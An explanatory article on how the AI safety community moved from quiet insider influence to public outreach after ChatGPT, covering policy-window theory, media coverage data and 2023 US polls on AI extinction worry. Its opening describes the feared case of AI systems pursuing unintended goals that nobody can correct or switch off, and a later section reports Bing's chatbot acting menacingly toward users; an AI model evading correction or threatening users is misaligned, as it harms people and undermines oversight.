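# Quiet or public? How the AI safety community rethought its communication about AI risk after ChatGPT

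## What was the quiet approach to AI risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The usual worry is that AI systems could become more capable than people while pursuing goals their makers did not intend, so nobody could correct them or switch them off. In their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) use the term "AI existential safety" for work to prevent harm on that scale.

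The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, funders and organisations working on AI risk. It has strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In the 2010s, much of its thinking came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the discussion site LessWrong. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists the foundation Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk as key funders. Technical safety teams were very small. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Google DeepMind probably had the second-largest in the world at the end of 2016, with three to four full-time researchers. OpenAI and Google Brain probably each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time researchers.

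The quiet approach was the AI safety community's practice, from about 2014 to 2022, of raising AI risk with selected insiders and avoiding campaigns aimed at the public. Campaigners would say the community played the "inside game" almost exclusively, meaning that it sought influence through private access to companies, officials and experts. Playing the "outside game" means seeking influence through public opinion, the press, protest and elections. For example, a group that wants cleaner rivers plays the inside game when its lawyer helps a ministry draft a rule, and the outside game when its members protest outside the ministry.

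Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes AI safety as a world of closed-door meetings and long, dense blog posts. Few people saw much point in explaining AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) to anyone who was not drafting policy. A researcher at an AI company explained the appeal of working quietly in a 2023 LessWrong thread, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*. ("Alignment" is the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) The researcher had expected for years that the subject would go mainstream and that the quality of discussion would then fall. The researcher saw no good way to improve a public debate, so planned to have detailed conversations with individuals and small groups, especially people making important decisions, and took a job inside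 a company largely for that reason.

Others went to Washington. Jason Matheny co-chaired the task force behind the US government's 2016 strategic plan for AI and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Another participant in the thread, who had lived in the city for about a year and a half, knew ten to twenty people there who worked on AI policy and had met perhaps a hundred. Most had started before 2022 in ordinary-looking think-tank and government jobs, and little of their work appeared on Twitter.

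### A norm, or too few people?

Part of the silence came from a lack of staff. In the same thread, someone who worked at FHI recalled proposing, around 2019, to head off a quarrel between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its catastrophic risks. The proposal included concrete steps, such as visiting each other's conferences, but nobody had time to take them. An early effort to test which public messages about existential risk hold up well also ended because there weren't enough people. This person wrote that FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation, but they got about a fifth of one junior employee's time.

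But people also held back on purpose, and they discouraged others from outreach. The organiser of the volunteers behind AI Safety Info, a website for newcomers, wrote in the thread that the community's thinkers had very little faith in public discussion and sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach. Another commenter said that people around MIRI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that taught reasoning skills, had more or less resisted any push for mass persuasion. In the commenter's admittedly crude model, these people thought that technical insight mattered most, and that other communications work would either take time away from it or corrupt people's judgement. In mid-2022, a contest offered prizes for short arguments about AI risk. One of the people behind it recalled that LessWrong users found it very controversial because it seemed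 political, although the organisers did not intend it for political outreach. The reaction discouraged people who wanted to do advocacy.

These are memories from 2023, when the public mood had already turned and hindsight was easy, so two older documents matter more. In August 2017 Zach Freitas-Groff asked on his blog whether AI safety work should include public outreach, and then reported the replies in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He wrote that the idea went "significantly against the grain" of most people in the field. The predominant view was that only research was useful so far and that even outreach to elites should wait, which is stricter than the quiet approach itself. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from before ChatGPT, reported a rough consensus among effective altruists that blunt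 public talk about AI risk would cause "social havoc". The norm was therefore real, and it seems to have worked through discouragement and disapproval, which did not need to be strong because the field had so few people to spare.

### Why they kept quiet

The fear of starting a race was probably the strongest reason for staying quiet. Warning people about AI means telling them that the technology will be enormously powerful and that its makers may not be able to control it. The first claim is easier to grasp and much more attractive, and a listener who takes in only that claim may decide to build the technology. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later online debate about Open Philanthropy, remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation. The speakers wanted to take seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon,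 but asked the audience to keep this private because they worried that other actors would conclude that AI was important to get into, without concluding that it was dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a 2023 piece excerpted in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, described a race as the main thing alignment people in the early 2010s were trying to avoid. DeepMind was the first big AI company, and the plan was to let it go slowly and avoid hype.

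People also expected the message to be misunderstood, since most of the public knew the subject from science fiction. Freitas-Groff's correspondents told him that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was little for the public to demand, and that regulation might constrain careful developers but not careless ones. They compared working on AI safety in 2017 to working on climate change in 1900.

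People also worried that the issue would split along party lines. A commenter on the LessWrong question *Why is increasing public awareness of AI safety not a priority?* said the Obama administration had great success in cutting mercury pollution, mostly outside public view, but little success with carbon dioxide, which everybody was fighting about. Another user replied that this had cause and effect backwards. Carbon dioxide became a public controversy, the user argued, because nobody can regulate it without hurting a lot of businesses and people. This is a good argument, and it applies to AI too. If restricting AI threatens large commercial interests, there will be a fight sooner or later whether or not anyone campaigns, and keeping quiet only affects who is ready for it.

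Credibility was another concern. *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk*, another forum post, argued that the most extreme talk about AI made effective altruists look "weird" and so used up influence that the movement needed for its other causes.

These worries rested on an older picture of how AGI would come about. Several participants in the 2023 thread recalled that in the early 2000s, the standard scenario was a bright programmer in a basement building a system that would quickly improve itself to superhuman level. Voters and regulators had no role in that scenario. It had become much less influential by the time ChatGPT appeared, but it had shaped what the field's founders thought was worth doing.

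Freitas-Groff himself was only partly persuaded. He thought that confrontational campaigns polarise people but that careful, friendly ones need not. He also thought campaigners could already pursue some goals, such as coordination among the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons.

### The exceptions

Some people still discussed AI risk publicly. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. It became a *New York Times* bestseller and, according to Transformer, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, released an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were among those who signed it. Rob Miles started a YouTube channel about AI safety in 2017. Kelsey Piper began writing for the news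 site Vox in 2018 and covered AI risk there.

AI risk did get some public coverage, and people who complained of total silence were corrected. In the LessWrong discussion of public awareness, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory listed opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, TED talks with millions of views, at least a dozen books and a documentary, but estimated that a typical news outlet still ran only a few articles a year on existential risk from AI, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate change.

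The Existential Risk Observatory was an exception to the quiet approach. The nonprofit was set up in 2021 to inform the public debate and was, to its staff's knowledge, the only institute with that specific aim. For 2022, it aimed to publish at least three articles in leading Dutch media and three in leading American media (Existential Risk Observatory, 2022).

Nearly all of this communication was explanation. Readers of *Superintelligence* learned why a very capable machine might be dangerous, but nobody asked them to write to their political representatives about it.

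### Katja Grace's complaint

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* came out on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, had by then been arguing for many months about whether to slow AI down, so the essay is a product of the quiet years. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down almost without argument. By her account, not speeding AI up was a popular principle, but people answered the suggestion of trying to slow it down with "of course not" and changed the subject.

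Grace was bothered most by a double standard. In her view, the community had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence, knowing how absurdly ambitious this was, yet it dismissed the idea of getting many people to agree not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. She acknowledged that she had only one person's view of a large community and that things might look different in Washington.

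One can want to slow AI without wanting to speak to the public, or the reverse, but in practice the two overlapped a good deal. Her list of ways to slow AI included the outside game: going on television, writing opinion pieces and stigmatising risky research. Several of the objections she had collected were ones people also raised against publicity.

The arms race argument says that if cautious people slow down, reckless ones win. Grace replied with some simple game theory. Suppose that a side loses one unit by building, that a side which builds alone takes ten units from the other, and that if either or both build, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each side loses ten units. The expected payoffs to one side are then as follows.

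| Your choice | The other side builds | The other side holds off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold off | −10 | 0 |

In an ordinary arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other side does. Here the best choice is to do what the other side does, and both sides are best off if neither builds. If the chance of disaster is low enough, the game becomes an arms race again, and if it is high enough, nobody should ever build. Grace said she had made the numbers up, so the model can't be used to determine which game the world is in. But it does show that "we are in a race" is a claim about probabilities, which people were making without calculating them.

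Another objection was that pushing for a slowdown meant "defecting" against AI researchers, who were often friends of the safety community and whose goodwill it needed. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected such a push to fail and to make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies and Luddites. Grace thought the moral language was backwards. Many AI researchers shared the concern (the median respondent in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10%), and she thought nobody was obliged to let them endanger the world. She accepted that they might well retaliate, but thought the honest way to describe this was "we might get punished", a practical risk to weigh against the benefits.

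She answered the worry about ignorant regulators by arguing that slowing a field down takes much less understanding than steering it, and that clumsy rules slow things down every day. This argument works if the aim is general delay, but it is less helpful to someone who, like Freitas-Groff's correspondents, wants to restrain the reckless developers and spare the careful ones.

She drew on her own conversations to dispute the claim that the public could never be convinced. She could not remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including Uber drivers, a makeup artist who ranted about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago who had a copy of *Homo Deus* open on the front seat. She guessed, without much confidence, that the immovable sceptics were mostly in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community, where people had status at stake in the argument. Her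 few conversations are weak evidence, and the Observatory's staff, who had tried to place articles on the subject, thought that a member of the public was not necessarily easier to convince than an expert.

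## What did ChatGPT change?

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes essays on request, as a free public website. More than one million people used it in the first week and 100 million within two months, according to *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023). In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) give some likely reasons why it drew much more discussion than earlier tools such as the image generator DALL-E. More jobs involve writing than making pictures, people find AI text harder to distinguish from human work than AI images, and Microsoft was building the technology into products many people already used.

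In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue onto the public and political agenda. ChatGPT's release qualifies under some scholars' definitions but not others.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "policy window" in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory, in which three "streams" run through government more or less independently. The problem stream consists of the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposals, which experts and officials develop whether or not anyone currently wants them. The politics stream consists of who holds power, what interest groups want and what politicians take the national mood to be. A policy window is an occasional chance to join a problem to a ready proposal while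 the politics is favourable, and it usually closes quickly.

A focusing event affects the problem stream. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. The disaster broke the deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but don't often change policy, because the issue is so contested that each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

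Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, made the idea precise enough to measure. In 1997 he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will attract.

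ChatGPT easily meets some of these conditions. It was sudden for the public, although GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model little known outside the field, had already surprised many specialists in 2020. One follower of the field recalled that GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from a single example and write semi-competent computer programs, both widely believed to be far off. ChatGPT also reached everyone at once, since a minister and a schoolteacher could open the same web page in the same week.

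ChatGPT's launch fits the definition of a focusing event much less well when it comes to harm. The launch wasn't a disaster, and the harms it brought to mind, such as cheating at school and lost writing jobs, had little to do with human extinction. It was also planned, whereas Birkland's working paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) describes focusing events as surprises that the main actors in a field don't control. Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the launch as carefully staged publicity.

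Kingdon's original idea was looser and fits better. A focusing event could be a crisis, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine because people were already vaguely aware of the problem. ChatGPT became a similar symbol of AI progress, and any legislator could try it in five minutes. So it seems fair to call the launch a focusing event in Kingdon's sense, but it drew attention to AI in general. People still had to argue that AI was dangerous, and in the particular way the AI safety community feared.

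### How much more attention did AI get?

News coverage of AI rose several-fold after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. The monthly average rose slightly more than sixfold, from 132 articles to 842 (their abstract says tenfold). Some outlets had hardly covered AI before; only about 1% of the Fox News articles, for example, came from the first six months. The real rise may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

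The tone changed too. The researchers used software to label the situations described in each sentence, and found language of danger or risk in 37.7% of the earlier articles and 44.8% of the later ones. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other put the shares at 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from practical matters such as fraud and abuse, but references to "AI risks" that named no particular harm also roughly doubled.

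Legislators also talked about AI more. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly, and found that discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI stayed much the same from 2020 to 2024 even as discussion increased, with a steady belief that governments can regulate AI effectively. The German research centre CAIS (no relation to the Center for AI Safety) reports their study in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

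In Sweden, academics led the newspaper debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI in the Swedish press between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14.

Public awareness of AI rose less than news coverage of it did. In late January 2023 the Monmouth University Poll asked 805 American adults whether they had heard of artificial intelligence, and 91% had, up from 70% in 2015. The share who had heard "a lot" about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%. ChatGPT can't explain the whole rise, since the two polls were eight years apart, but 60% had already heard of products like ChatGPT, which was two months old. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) reports that 26% of Americans had heard or read "a lot" about AI in December 2022 and 33% in August 2023, when another 56% had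 heard only "a little". The seven-point rise is more than sampling error in a survey of 11,000 people, but it is small compared with a sixfold rise in news coverage.

Awareness of an issue also doesn't imply salience, which is how much the issue is on people's minds when nobody has asked about it. A person can have heard a lot about AI and never think of it when voting.

### ChatGPT or the months after it?

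Much of this evidence reflects both ChatGPT and the events that followed it. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing that behaved erratically and sometimes menacingly towards users. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, said he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI.

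| Evidence | Period | Which of these events does it include? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets about ChatGPT, Rauchfleisch and colleagues | 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023 | None |
| Awareness, Monmouth University Poll | April 2015 compared with January 2023 | None, but nearly eight years of other AI news |
| News articles, Ryazanov and colleagues | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | Bing, GPT-4 and Hinton |
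| Awareness, Pew Research Center | December 2022 compared with August 2023 | Bing, GPT-4 and Hinton |

Pew ran its first survey about two weeks after the launch, so the seven-point rise it found leaves out anything people learned in those two weeks. Ryazanov and colleagues make no claim about cause, and the second six-month period in their study also includes both open letters that AI safety groups organised that spring.

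The clearest evidence on the launch itself comes from Rauchfleisch and colleagues, who analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. People with programming or mathematical skills joined the conversation early and were more positive, while people who write for work joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical over the two months studied, mainly because sceptics joined, as the early enthusiasts had not changed their minds much. Twitter users don't represent the general public, and most of this scepticism was probably about jobs and quality. Still, the result suggests that ChatGPT's first effect was to bring new people into the argument, including many whom nobody in AI safety had tried to reach.

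The events of the following months probably did more than the release itself to spread the idea that AI might be dangerous. I infer this from the order of events, since no study cited here separates their effects, but it agrees with research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which found that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates rather than after a single event. Bing's chatbot let people watch an AI system misbehave in ways its maker had not intended, and Hinton gave warnings that nobody could dismiss as ignorant of the technology. If nothing had followed ChatGPT's release, the public might well have seen it as just a tool for homework and office work. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, likewise attributes a change in the British government's approach to the combined releases of late 2022 and early 2023.

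### Was AI's power still a secret worth keeping?

The fear of starting a race had rested on the idea that warning people about AI would also attract developers to it. By early 2023, OpenAI had already drawn attention to AI by releasing ChatGPT. Anybody who doubted that AI was becoming powerful could try it for free, and companies were competing openly. Ryazanov and colleagues quote an article relaying a *New York Times* report that Google's chief executive had issued a "code red" over ChatGPT's threat to the company's search business. A safety researcher who declined a newspaper interview at that point was no longer keeping rival developers from learning how powerful AI was becoming.

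One can reply that ChatGPT revealed only what a chatbot could do in 2022. People who warn about superintelligence add that far more powerful systems may follow, and investors, generals or ambitious students may take that as a reason to pursue them. Publicity can therefore still draw in money, governments and talent that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that attention has this effect. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat ChatGPT as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. In the legislatures that Suter and colleagues studied, American speakers emphasised defence and Singaporean ones tied AI to economic innovation and the workforce, which does not suggest that they wanted less AI.

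But these studies describe the effect of a product launch and the boom that followed. They don't show that warnings about extinction added to that effect, and any addition was probably small next to that of a product with 100 million users. The reply is strongest for governments, which could commit far more resources than they had by 2023. Even there, it is an odd defence of the quiet approach, because the inside game was aimed at officials and company executives, and a private briefing can advertise AI's power at least as well as an article for the general public. After ChatGPT, the race argument was a poor reason to avoid warning the public in particular, though it remained a reason to consider how a warning would sound to a defence ministry.

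### Who saw it coming?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says that even before ChatGPT appeared he expected a surge of interest. He wrote in 2023 that he had long thought Google would see AI as a mortal threat to its search engine once language models scored well enough on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and that he had expected this to happen that year. He also mentioned a rich person's party where many well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI. He therefore did substantially less technical work in 2022 and spent the time on outreach and on introductory documents for experts and the public. He held back one finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4.

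This is his own account, written afterwards, but the work predates the rush of interest, and Google reacted roughly as he had predicted. One reader doubted that timing a paper was worth the trouble and guessed that earlier is better, since other researchers get longer to build on the work and the author can promote it again when journalists become interested.

Most people had no such plan. The researcher at an AI company who preferred detailed conversations to public debate was surprised by how suddenly the subject went mainstream. The researcher had assumed the community would ask for more as it gradually convinced more people, and said that anyone who had foreseen the jump would have wanted some "huge asks" ready. Another person had started a non-technical book on AI safety in June 2022 and a year later still hoped to publish it that October. This person thought a large donor should have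 spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and other catastrophic risks.

In late 2022, the AI safety community had very few policy proposals that were thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement, which is how Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a strong proposal. Policy scholars would have expected this to cause trouble. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that officials' attention jumps from issue to issue, while a workable proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. He quotes Kingdon's warning that once a window for policy change opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

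Plenty of other AI policy already existed. *Looking through a policy window* analyses 63 key strategic documents on AI that the US federal government identified from 2016 to 2020, and *How new issues become polarized* counts more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms that American states considered between 2019 and 2022. Much of the early state legislation covered the public sector's own use of AI. Officials who suddenly wanted to act on AI in 2023 therefore already had drafts they could use, but most of these addressed other problems.

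In 2023, defenders of the field repeated the old argument that there had been nothing to ask for, and one added that any media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. The person who had started the discussion replied that one can delay a danger without knowing how to remove it. MIRI, for instance, could have set up a policy group in Washington years earlier to press for rules on large training runs or on the production of AI chips. The objection about outdated plans is reasonable for slogans and talking points, but less so for rules on chips, because every large developer needed chips throughout the period. One person working on AI policy in Washington reported direct successes in restricting China's access to AI chips and its ability to make them, and regarded this as a precondition for American oversight of AI production.

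## How worried was the public in 2023?

In the first half of 2023, about half of Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI could wipe out humanity. More people supported a pause in AI development than opposed one. But few expected extinction soon, and most said they seldom worried about AI in daily life. The figures range from 9% in one poll to 61% in another, mainly because pollsters asked about different things.

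### What did the pollsters ask?

The Monmouth University Poll of January 2023 used live phone interviews. YouGov (2023), which surveys people who have signed up to its online panel, asked about extinction on 3 April, shortly after the Future of Life Institute published its "pause letter", which asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Critics worried that earlier questions about the letter and about AI overtaking human intelligence had biased the answers. YouGov therefore repeated the extinction question a few days later, before mentioning a pause and alongside eight other threats, and got the same result.

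The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) ran a poll in April. Its researchers Elsey and Moss (2023) reported another, from June, in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. That poll tested the Center for AI Safety's "extinction statement" of 30 May, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* covers a May survey by Reuters and the pollster Ipsos.

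| Poll, 2023 | Respondents | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monmouth University Poll, 26–30 January | 805 adults, phone | How worried are you that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults, online | How concerned are you, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
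| YouGov, 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens, online | Almost the same, but people could first say it was impossible | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults, online | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 10 years? In the next 50? | At least moderately likely: 9% (10 years), 22% (50 years) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 9–15 May | 4,415 adults, online | Do you agree that AI could put humanity's future at risk? | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed |
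| Elsey and Moss, 2–3 June | 2,407 adults, online | Do you agree with the extinction statement? | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |

### Why do the figures differ so much?

Agree-or-disagree questions produced the two highest figures. People tend to agree with statements, partly out of politeness and partly because disagreeing takes more thought. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), AI Impacts' list of 45 polls, last updated in January 2024, includes an older example. In 2017, Morning Consult found that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to pick the likeliest cause of extinction from a list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. The two polls were six years apart and used different samples, but no other poll suggests that fear of AI fell sharply in between. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from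 the form of the question.

The answer options also affect how worried the public appears. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, used YouGov to ask voters how concerned they were about a threat to the existence of the human race. AI Impacts records that 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned, so 76% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov's own question had two options for people who were concerned and two for people who weren't. YouGov found that 46% were concerned in April and 43% in November, when it surveyed 1,989 adults. Counting only "extremely" and "very" concerned in the AI Policy Institute's poll also gives 43%.

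In a YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, half that share thought extinction was at least moderately likely, and fewer than one in ten did when it asked about the next ten years. Someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity in 2500 could truthfully answer yes to YouGov and no to Rethink Priorities.

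"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might use it to express how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but would be terrible could reasonably answer "very concerned".

People's answers also depend on how pollsters describe AI. Monmouth University Poll interviewers told people that AI is sometimes called "computers being able to think for themselves", and just before the extinction question they asked about armed drones that choose which buildings to attack. Only 9% of people in that poll expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found that 48% did. It called this its biggest disagreement with earlier polls and suggested that describing machines as thinking for themselves brings hostile robots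 to mind. Another likely reason is that Monmouth let people choose "about equal amounts" of harm and good, and 46% did, while Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations and only 19% ended up in the middle.

### How many people wanted a pause?

In a YouGov poll on 3 April, 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. In the question, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The question looks leading, since it gave only one side and people may defer to prominent signatories.

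YouGov tested this in its second survey by randomly assigning people to one of three wordings. Support was 57% for a plain question with no arguments, 61% for the original wording, and 60% for a version that added the critics' case. Opposition was between 19% and 22%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. The wording probably had no large effect, but each group had only about 330 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups was nearly 8 percentage points, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

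Support for the original wording was 8 points lower in the second survey than in the first, about a week earlier. That gap is bigger than any between the three wordings. News of the letter may have faded, or questions asked earlier in the first survey may have raised support.

Rethink Priorities told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against. It thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower support, but YouGov's balanced version hadn't lowered support, so the different pool of respondents may be the better explanation. In July the AI Policy Institute asked about the stronger demand of "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and found 49% in favour and 25% against. Across these wordings, about half of respondents or more wanted a pause, and supporters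 outnumbered opponents by roughly two to one or more.

### Who answered the surveys?

Most of these polls used opt-in samples of people who had volunteered to take online surveys, usually for a small payment. Elsey and Moss, for example, paid £0.60 for a survey of about four minutes. Monmouth drew most of its phone numbers at random, which gave people who would never join a survey website a chance of taking part.

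Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting it, which means counting some people's answers more heavily until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Monmouth University found in 2015 that 28% of college graduates were worried about AI threatening humanity's existence, compared with about half of everyone else. If graduates made up 60% of an online sample, about 37% of the sample would be worried before weighting. Weighting graduates down to their actual share of the population, around a third, would raise that figure to about 43%.

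Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method called multilevel regression and poststratification. Its researchers estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They used these estimates to predict how people with each combination of those traits would answer, then averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of Americans with that combination.

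Neither method can correct for traits that nobody measured. If graduates who take paid surveys think differently about AI from graduates who don't, the error remains. The results by age show some sign of a problem like this. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. In YouGov's second April survey the pattern was reversed, with 30% of people aged 65 and over concerned and 60% of those under 30. Chance can hardly explain such a large reversal. One possibility is that older people who join online panels are unusually comfortable with technology. Rethink Priorities found that people who rarely use the internet tended to be more concerned about AI, which would mean that online polls understate the worry of older Americans.

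### Did people mean it?

Many respondents had probably never thought about AI and extinction until a pollster asked. People in that position often make up an answer on the spot, which Rethink Priorities called a "pseudo-opinion".

Naming a vivid cause of human extinction seems to create some of the concern that a poll then measures, and YouGov's survey gives a rough idea of how much. Early in the survey, before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% of respondents were concerned. When it then asked about nine specific threats, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, although anyone worried about that should also be worried about human extinction in general. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were that concerned about all nine threats.

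People also accept conflicting claims. Rethink Priorities estimated that in April 2023, 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, covered by Android Central (2025), 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". It seems more likely that many people had no settled view and found whichever claim they heard plausible than that two and a half years of rapid AI progress made them doubt AI would surpass people.

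Still, far more people were concerned about AI (46%) than about aliens or a global inability to have children (31%). That was slightly more than were concerned about an act of God (42%), and slightly fewer than were concerned about climate change (52%) or pandemics (53%). The 46% figure therefore reflects more than a habit of saying yes, though it overstates how many people held a considered view.

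### What chance of extinction did people give?

In June 2023 Elsey and Moss asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but typical answers were lower. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. About 13% of respondents said there was no chance.

All of these can be true together, as in this invented set of ten answers: 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 65 and 80. The total is 262, so the mean is 26.2. The median is 15, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, and the mode, or most common answer, is 1. The three people with the highest answers account for 195 of the 262 points, or almost three-quarters of the mean. If the person who answered 80 had answered 30 instead, the mean would drop to 21.2 and the median would still be 15.

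Elsey and Moss warned that people may give a percentage without understanding what it implies, and that their answers could depend heavily on the options they see. An earlier poll suggests they were right to worry. In March 2023 the pollster Public First asked 2,052 people to choose from six options for the risk that an advanced AI would make humanity extinct in the next hundred years. The median answer was 1%, the third-lowest option. People who have no idea often pick something near the middle of a list, and when they can write any number from 0 to 100 they may well write 50. Neither 1% nor 15% is a reliable measure of what Americans believed, and quoting the 26% average alone is misleading.

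### Was the worry new?

Much of the worry long predated ChatGPT. When Monmouth University first asked its extinction question, by phone in the spring of 2015, 44% of 1,005 adults were worried. In January 2023, 55% were worried when asked the same question, a bigger rise than sampling error is likely to produce, even with that poll's 5.7-point margin of error. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. But the surrounding questions had changed a little: in 2023 the interviewers had also asked about ChatGPT and about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as it does drugs, and a question about regulation may lead people to think there is something to fear.

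ChatGPT had been out for two months by then, but it probably wasn't the whole reason for the rise. In both years people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

Scott Rasmussen, a pollster no longer connected with Rasmussen Reports, ran another early survey. His release, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat* (2019), describes an online poll of 1,004 registered voters, conducted with HarrisX on 17–18 April 2019. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) quotes the result as 57% who thought AI "at least somewhat of a threat to the human race" and 43% who disagreed. Those figures add up to 100%, so the poll seems not to have offered an undecided option. The 57% also includes people who were only mildly concerned. Only about 16% called AI a very serious threat, according to KREM's *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial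 intelligence, poll finds*. A 2018 Brookings survey on AI Impacts' list found that 32% considered AI a threat to humans, 24% did not, and the remaining 44% gave neither answer.

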